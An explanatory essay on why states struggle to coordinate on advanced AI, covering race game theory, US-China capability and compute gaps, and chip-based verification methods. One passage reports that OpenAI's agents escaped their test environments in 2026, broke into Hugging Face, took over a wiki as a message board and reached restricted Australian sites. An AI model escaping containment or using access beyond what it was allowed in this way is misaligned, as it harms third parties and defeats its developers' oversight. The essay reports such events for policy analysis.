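# Why states struggle to coordinate on advanced AI, and why company promises are a weak substitute

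## What is the coordination problem, and who are the parties to it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. But a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind one that does not. The coordination problem is that parties who would all accept restraint if the others did may still race, because none of them can count on the others to hold back.

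Two more terms describe AI that may come later. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work as well as people can. This is close to the definition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly higher standard, the level of the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Rendall and colleagues think it could follow AGI quickly, since AI systems good at AI research could help build their own successors.

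On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The term may therefore mean any AI in a US government document, while researchers still use "superintelligence" in the older sense.

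Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so its maker cannot recall it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, some of the most powerful AI systems in the world are open-weight.

The dangers people have in mind are misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. Misuse includes a person without expert training getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. How likely that is depends partly on the makers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether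 they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways instability could lead to war. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capability as they would missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. And a government that expects AI to expose its nuclear submarines may be tempted to strike early. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but they reply that an unfounded fear could still make a state quick to attack.

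### The argument in steps

The case that these dangers call for coordination, and that coordination will be hard to get, runs like this:

1. Advanced AI carries risks that cross borders.
2. Caution costs time or money.
3. No authority stands above states and could make all of them cautious at once.
4. Each state therefore hesitates to restrain its companies, for fear of giving a rival the lead.
5. Restraint then falls to the companies, which face the same competition.

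Each step is a claim about the world, and evidence could count against any of them.

An AI developer's mistakes can harm other countries, and this has already happened on a modest scale. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists what OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) did after they escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. In Australia, they gained access to an app for parks in New South Wales and to a site with Medicare statistics that was closed to the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

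It is hard to measure how much caution slows AI development. Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that a country can always go faster by moving resources away from risk mitigation. Parrack is less sure. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a developer that kept a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and lose little or no time overall. If that were generally true, much of the argument would no longer hold, because being careful would not require a company to give up its lead.

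Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states, not chaos. A company that breaks the law can end up in court, but a state that breaks its word to another state mostly faces whatever that state can do in response. International bodies could in principle exercise some authority over states on AI, but the present US government does not want them to. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes it as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI.

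The United States explicitly ties its reluctance to restrain AI companies to international competition. The Trump administration subtitled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning it. But fear of a rival does not rule out all regulation. Werbach points out that China has been readier than the United States to pass laws on AI, including requirements for public chatbots, and the European Union has its own AI Act. The rules Werbach describes mostly concern what a developer may put into use and for what purpose. A government that capped how fast its own leading companies could advance, while its rival did not, would be much better evidence against the argument that rivalry makes states hesitate to restrain their companies.

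That leaves the companies, six of which agreed to police themselves in the White House Accord of September 2026. Karpf describes the industry as a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' money. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Anthropic's founders had hoped instead for a "race to the top" in which companies would compete on safety. If customers and investors rewarded safety strongly enough, competition would push companies towards restraint, and the last step of the argument would fail. Amodei still hopes for this, but has concluded that work on preventing risks cannot keep up unless capabilities also advance more slowly.

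### Companies within a country, and states among themselves

Abraham and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and everyone may end up worse off. They find it "both among firms and among countries". The two levels need separate treatment because a government has authority over the companies in its territory, but no comparable body has authority over governments.

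Congress could bind every American AI company with a single law, so none would fall behind another by obeying it. But the law would not bind developers in China, and its opponents would certainly point this out. A private pact among the American companies would have the same gap, and there might be no court or regulator to enforce it.

An agreement between states can fail because companies or people outside government don't go along with it. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would have to make its own companies comply, which would require knowing what they were training and on which chips. Each company would still face domestic competitors, so it would have a reason to work right up to the limit or look for a way around it. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because once people in other countries have downloaded a capable model, they can keep building on it whatever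 the two governments have signed.

Formal models often simplify this. The one by Abraham and colleagues has two countries as players and assumes that they guide what their firms do, which is reasonable for a study of governments. But it leaves out the situation in September 2026, when the heads of leading American companies were asking for a slower pace while the US president was vowing not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

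### The parties

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, and they have a lot of money at stake. Basu reported that in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

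In China the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba and Baidu. Werbach notes that they have moved towards releasing their best models as open weights, no doubt with the state's encouragement, and that AGI matters less to China's leading developers than to American ones. *China is running multiple AI races*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, similarly describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing has emphasized.

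The United States and China have not always seen the AI contest the same way. Werbach writes that under President Biden, the United States treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win. It tried to delay Chinese frontier development and promoted safe development at home. Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI is closer to that view than to the Trump administration's view that the race has a winner. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Both governments have an interest in preventing frontier AI from behaving in ways its makers did not intend. But Werbach doubts that either would give up using AI for hacking or espionage, and some of the most dangerous capabilities are useful for those purposes.

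Chip suppliers matter because they determine how much compute each side can have. The American company Nvidia is far ahead of its Chinese competitor Huawei, which makes weaker chips and fewer of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies chip performance by the number of chips and estimates Huawei's total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment help maintain this gap. Nvidia also has a direct political role, having signed the White House Accord alongside the five American developers.

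The European Union and the middle powers, states with some influence but far less than a superpower, are in a weaker position. The EU passed the first comprehensive AI law in 2024, which bans certain uses, such as social scoring. Werbach credits the United Kingdom and Singapore with making the evaluation of AI systems central to their national strategies. The EU and the middle powers can set terms for what companies sell or deploy on their territory. They have much less say over how fast developers in California or Beijing work, but they may have to live with the results, as Germany and Australia found out in 2026.

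### How close the race is

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, and the 93 days are counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to reach that score. The leading model by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

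A lag measured this way grows even when nobody releases anything. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and grew by a day each day after that, though a better Chinese model would have shortened it immediately. The measure also leaves out private models, as Raschka says, so developers may have reached these scores earlier than their public releases show. It compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but it is a rough guide to the national gap because the leading Chinese developers publish so many of their best models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind, at 177 days.

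Estimates of the gap vary with the measure used. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given Kimi a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, which would suggest a very small gap. Dan Wang estimates in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that American developers lead Chinese developers by six to nine months.

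The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI compute, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, the range is roughly 3% to 12%, so the gap is large despite the considerable uncertainty.

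These are single sites, and a country with many mid-sized data centres could have more compute than a country with one very large one. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total compute as China, and Wang estimates about seven times as much.

A lead in compute is harder to take away than a lead in models. Parrack warns that China could erase much of a lead in models overnight by stealing a model's weights or training its own models on the outputs of American ones. Having more compute lets a country run more experiments and put more AI systems to work, but research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack still concludes that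 the United States has enough of a lead to slow its frontier research. Wang starts from similar figures for compute but emphasizes that the head start is only a few months, and urges Americans to pull ahead.

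## Why might two governments race even if both fear the outcome?

Parrack and Wang start from similar figures but give opposite advice, so the size of the American lead is not enough to decide whether to race. A government would also want to know what coming first is worth, how much moving faster improves its chances, and how bad an accident could be. Abraham and colleagues combine these factors in a game-theoretic model of two countries and show how both can end up racing even though both would rather not.

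### The model

The two countries choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. One country gets there first and receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller payoff B, which is still above zero because a country can adopt technology it did not invent. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

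If both countries are cautious, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If both race, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B − c. If only one races, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c, and the cautious country expects xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Now take one country and suppose its rival is cautious. Accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the cost c. So racing pays if

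(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose instead that the rival is already racing. Both countries will then incur c whatever the first one does. Accelerating raises the first country's chance from x back to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), without adding to c. So if the rival races, the first country always does better by racing too.

When the inequality holds, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. When c is the larger quantity, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

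If, purely for illustration, A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, racing gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the game changes when c exceeds 16.

| Shared cost | Both cautious | Both race | One races alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 each | 50 each | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other |
| c = 25 | 60 each | 35 each | 51 for the racer, 19 for the other |

With c = 10, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival races. So both race and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. With c = 25, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back, since it would get 51 instead of 60. But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing too, getting 35 instead of 19.

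A government can therefore be very afraid of AGI and still race because it thinks its rival will. Holding back is the better bet only if q, the chance that the rival is cautious, is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c (author's own calculation). That threshold is 64% when c = 25 and 32% when c = 50. Greater danger lowers the trust each side needs to hold back, but never to zero. Anything that lets each government see what the other is doing would raise q, which is one reason Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

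### When the choice comes round again

Governments can change course while AGI is still some way off, so Abraham and colleagues also model a series of rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p. If it does arrive, the countries get the payoffs above and the game ends. If it doesn't, each country gets an interim return from ordinary AI progress and they play again. This return is C for each country when both are cautious, and F for a country that races alone.

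In the simpler version, each country picks a pace at the start and sticks to it. Caution on both sides is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With c = 10, the part in square brackets is 6. If p is 0.9, caution has to return at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone would. If p is 0.5, it has to return at least 6 more, and if p is 0.2, at least 24 more. The closer AGI is, the more the final prize outweighs anything a country earns before then. Even the mildest of these conditions looks demanding, because a country that raced alone might well earn more from AI in the meantime than it would through caution.

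With c = 25, the result reverses. The bracket is now −9, so both countries stay cautious even if racing alone would return up to 9 more per round at p = 0.5, or up to 36 more at p = 0.2. Cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches only if the final round is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides think the harm from the disaster would exceed the gains from racing, the approach of AGI gives each a stronger reason to keep a truce.

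In the other version, the countries can react to what happened in earlier rounds. Both start out cautious, but if either accelerates, both race from then on. Suppose for simplicity that interim returns are the same whatever anyone does, and go back to c = 10. Keeping the truce is worth 60. A country that breaks it gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, because it is then stuck in a race. Breaking the truce is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5% (author's own calculation). So the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma while AGI looks distant. It fails when AGI looks close, because a country that cheats may win before the other can retaliate.

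In practice, a "round" lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice cheating and respond. If that takes a year rather than a month, AGI is more likely to arrive before the response, which makes cheating more attractive.

The model also keeps p fixed, so it compares a race in which AGI is far off with one in which AGI is close, rather than following a single race from start to finish. That probably makes cooperation look easier than it is. If both governments could foresee the round in which cheating would become the better choice, neither would expect the other to hold back in that round. Neither would then have anything to lose by cheating one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. Abraham and colleagues point out that this destroys cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Not knowing when AGI will arrive helps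 cooperation in this respect.

### What if the careful side wins?

One assumption is that if one country races and the other is careful, both incur c in full, even when the careful country gets to AGI first. That is odd if the main danger is a badly made AGI, because nobody has made one at that point.

Suppose instead that the disaster happens only when an accelerating country wins. With the same numbers, a lone racer wins 70% of the time, so the expected cost of a one-sided race falls from c to 0.7c. The author's own calculation then gives three cases:

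- If c is below about 23, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.
- If c is between about 23 and 53, the countries are in a coordination game.
- If c is above about 53, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The last case cannot occur in the original model. It arises now because a careful country that stays in the contest has a 30% chance of winning and preventing the disaster, whereas disaster would be certain if it accelerated too. A sufficiently frightened government would therefore hold back even against a rival that was sure to race. But the change also makes racing alone look less dangerous, so the prisoner's dilemma extends up to 23 instead of 16.

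Which version is more realistic depends on the danger. The race itself could lead to a war between great powers, whoever was winning, which fits the original assumption. Losing control of an AI system requires somebody to build one that escapes human control, so a careful winner might prevent it. But the winner would also have to stop the loser from finishing a carelessly built system a few months later.

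The original model also treats two racing countries as no more dangerous than one, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. They assume that any acceleration brings a loss. If that loss is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, a country facing a racing rival gets 34 by holding back and 30 by racing, while a country racing against a cautious rival still gets 66 (author's own calculation). This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to race if the other will back down, and to back down if the other won't. Each government then has an incentive to look as though nothing could stop it from racing. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but that conclusion relies on the loss being the same whether one country races or both do.

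### A disaster that drops out of the sum

In the original model, a large enough disaster (a high c) turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster makes no difference.

In this model AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and it turns out safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each side suffers a loss D. The side that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

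- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares leading with following. Leading is better than following when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), but it has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A government in this range deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

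Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. A government will then deploy once V passes 12.5. If D is 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 37.5. If D is 1,000, V must be above 262.5, but the government still deploys once V passes 12.5. Making the disaster ten times worse therefore does not delay deployment, and it widens the suicide region from 25 to 250.

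Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Holding off on deploying AGI doesn't protect a government in the same way, because a rival's AGI could still ruin it.

Mistrust strengthens the incentive to race. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.75, it has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.05 × D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D = 100, the point at which it deploys falls from 12.5 to 6.25. The government that most fears catastrophe and least trusts its rival's precautions therefore has the most reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified building advanced AI themselves.

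The cancellation is the same step that removed c from Abraham and colleagues' model when the rival was already racing. Tan explicitly says that that model describes governments that can still choose whether to start a race, while the suicide region describes governments already in one.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. The follower's payoff assumes that the leader goes ahead at once, with the same chance of success. Yet two governments in the suicide region would both be better off if neither deployed, since each would get zero instead of an expected loss. They would also have a reason to wait, because Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer people work on safety. Tan leaves estimating the value of that wait to future research. The model therefore gives good grounds for doubting that fear alone will stop a race, but it does not rule out that an agreement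 could. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Dividing the prize equally would remove the suicide region.

### People in a laboratory race

These models describe rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using 471 participants recruited online and paired as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied split it.

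A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their appetite for risk would affect how safely they played. The data supported neither. The 10% group, which was added later, did differ from the other two. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of that difference, but its regression estimates point to more unsafe play in the 10% group.

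The best predictor of whether participants chose unsafe development was their rival's last move. In the simpler regressions, their odds of choosing it were more than twice as high if their rival had just done so. This fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which the only result that holds throughout is that racing is the best reply to racing.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both had played safe, but the effect only just reached statistical significance in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) and was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in front more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original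 predictions had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment with the falling-behind effect as the registered prediction.

The experiment also differs from the models in important ways. Its setbacks hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models describe disasters that hit everyone. A private risk should be a better deterrent because the rival doesn't share the loss, but raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect. Until a setback occurred, mutual unsafe play also paid each player 2 units per round, against 1 for mutual safe play. And members of the public playing online for small sums may not behave much like governments.

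### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

People who want their country to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with that game and change the payoffs one at a time until it becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
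|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Winning is worth less | 3 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 5 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The first change reflects several separate dangers, including misuse by whoever controls AGI and a preventive war by a country that thinks it is losing. These dangers would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem of making AI do what its makers intend. Racing also leaves less time to work on that problem. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

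The second change concerns what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let one country dominate the rest. They doubt that reaching AGI slightly earlier would provide this. The loser might have a system almost as good, steal the winner's, or sabotage the winner's data centres. The winner's lead could grow very quickly if AI systems began improving themselves, but this is also when people would be most likely to lose control of them, and a government that had lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate other countries.

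Countries still have an incentive to race after these two changes. In the third row of the table, a country facing a cautious rival gets 3 whether it races or not, and a country facing a racing rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing never leaves it worse off. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation brings its own gains, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. Anyone who thinks such cooperation is unachievable can accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

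Supporters of racing also reply that the rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it could be certain of that. They argue that it never could be, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. They raise, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If extinction would be much worse, and if a cautious country can reduce the danger by holding back, even certainty that the rival will race might not justify racing, as was the case above when c passed 53.

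The best-known argument for racing is that a lead is good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast was reportedly influential in Washington, argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" some of its lead by pausing to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that China would first have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that under the Trump administration. But these objections concern what governments would do with a lead. Having one could still help, since a country with no margin would find it harder to pause.

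#### Does a close race favour a truce?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the release was a reason to cooperate. It describes a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent has ten miles to go. If both runners are on the starting line and can agree to call off the race, they should. The more even the contest, the more seriously each side has to take the prospect of losing.

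An AI lead might build on itself, with each step forward worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib call this "momentum" and agree that it would give a country that was already well ahead a reason to continue. But they argue that it gives two evenly matched countries little reason to start, because their first investments would gain them the least and each could cancel out the other's by spending the same amount.

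This is a good argument for wanting a truce, but it doesn't show that a truce would last. Extra speed probably matters most when two rivals are level, because a small gain can decide who wins. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, x may be well below one half in a close race, which raises the reward for cheating. And two countries that match each other's spending to stay level are already racing.

It is also unclear whether the United States and China are close in the race. The three-month gap between their models looks like a near tie, but the gap in compute is far wider. An American official who thinks models matter most should find the footrace argument persuasive, but one who thinks compute matters most may not.

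#### What exactly is the prize?

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, arrive at the stag hunt by a different argument. They point out that one country's use of an AI model, such as DeepSeek's open models, does not stop another from using it. A developer can block users, as OpenAI did in China, but it does so by choice, not because the model is scarce. Countries therefore have more to gain from trading and from jointly preventing mistakes, such as a crisis in which each overestimates the threat from the other.

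This works well for AI as a commercial product, but less well for military advantage. Two countries can both use a model to find new drugs, but they cannot both have military superiority over each other. Whether the contest resembles a stag hunt depends on how much of A comes from wealth and knowledge, which both can enjoy, and how much from power over the rival.

How fast AI spreads through armies and economies matters for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice before they change much. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose 2023 work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, looked at earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and judged that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. If they are right, the country that comes second has time to catch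 up, and B is closer to A. In the worked example with c = 10, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once B rises from 20 to more than 50. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second might even be an advantage if the follower can learn from the leader, though their model leaves this out.

Those who favor racing can answer that AI, unlike past technologies, could help invent its own successors. Slow adoption would protect the loser of a race only if research also stayed fairly slow. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. An army that took five years to adopt new weapons could then be decades out of date by the time it finished.

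### How Washington and Beijing see the payoffs

In public, the US government talks as though winning the AI race would bring enormous benefits. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But in December 2025, as Babic and Wong note, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. A government that expected the loser of the race to be at the winner's mercy would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. Officials might have thought that Chinese dependence on American chips was worth more than the help the chips gave China, but this too suggests that they did not expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

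Chinese views are harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from competitive policies and know more about AI than the officials they lobby. None of this shows what Chinese leaders say in private, and a government that was racing might well keep quiet about it.

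Evidence about c, the expected cost of a disaster, is even scarcer. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would put their estimate of c close to zero. Even officials who took the danger seriously might accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

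Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same payoffs. Suppose Washington puts c at 10 and Beijing puts it at 25, with everything else as in the worked example. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would keep a truce if Washington did, but if it understands Washington's payoffs, its best reply is to race too. By its own estimate, it then gets 35 instead of 60. So one government that isn't frightened enough can make both race. Even if Washington were frightened, Beijing's mistaken belief that it wasn't would be enough to make both race.

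## How could one state check that another is keeping an AI agreement?

Restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, as the coordination game above illustrates and as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. A promise adds little confidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause if AI became intolerably risky, because China might continue.

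Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. It can raise each side's estimate of the other's caution, and it makes cheating less attractive. In the repeated game above with c = 10, breaking a truce was worthwhile only if AGI was more than 62.5% likely to arrive before the rival could respond. Imperfect inspections could therefore be enough to deter cheating, if they had about a 40% chance of catching it in time for the rival to respond.

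Governments still make promises without ways to check that they are kept. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### How AI differs from missiles

AI models are harder to count than missiles because a model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. Finding the chips doesn't reveal their purpose, since the chips that run a chatbot can also train a military model. Even close up, training a model and running it for users (known as inference) look similar, because both consist of basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as a central difficulty. Algorithms also improve, so a given capability takes less compute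 each year, and a compute limit that was strict when governments signed it becomes loose.

Most proposals start with chips because hardware is much easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips, which usually sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and have conspicuous cooling equipment.

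An inspector has to check that the declared chips are being used as their owner says, and that there are no undeclared chips. Arms controllers call these two requirements correctness and completeness.

### The methods

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to get ready. Their figures date from November 2024.

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | Time to get ready |
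|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Declared chips exist and stay put | Visits and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | A secure key in each chip, but no visits | 2–4 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Groups of chips can't easily train together | Visits and control of cabling, but no code | Under 1 year |
| Partial re-computation | A declared training run happened as described | Code, data and model, in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
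| Secure processors in sealed enclosures | What each chip is doing | New chips, or physical access to existing ones | 2–5 years |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | None | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that somebody knows about | Staff | Under 1 year |

The longer estimates assume that someone does the development work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expected that states could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers made substantial progress. Sixteen months later, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and called for more research and testing.

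#### Counting and locating chips

Each state would declare its data centres and enter every AI chip in a registry. Inspectors would then visit, check the identifiers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed or swapped any chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour.

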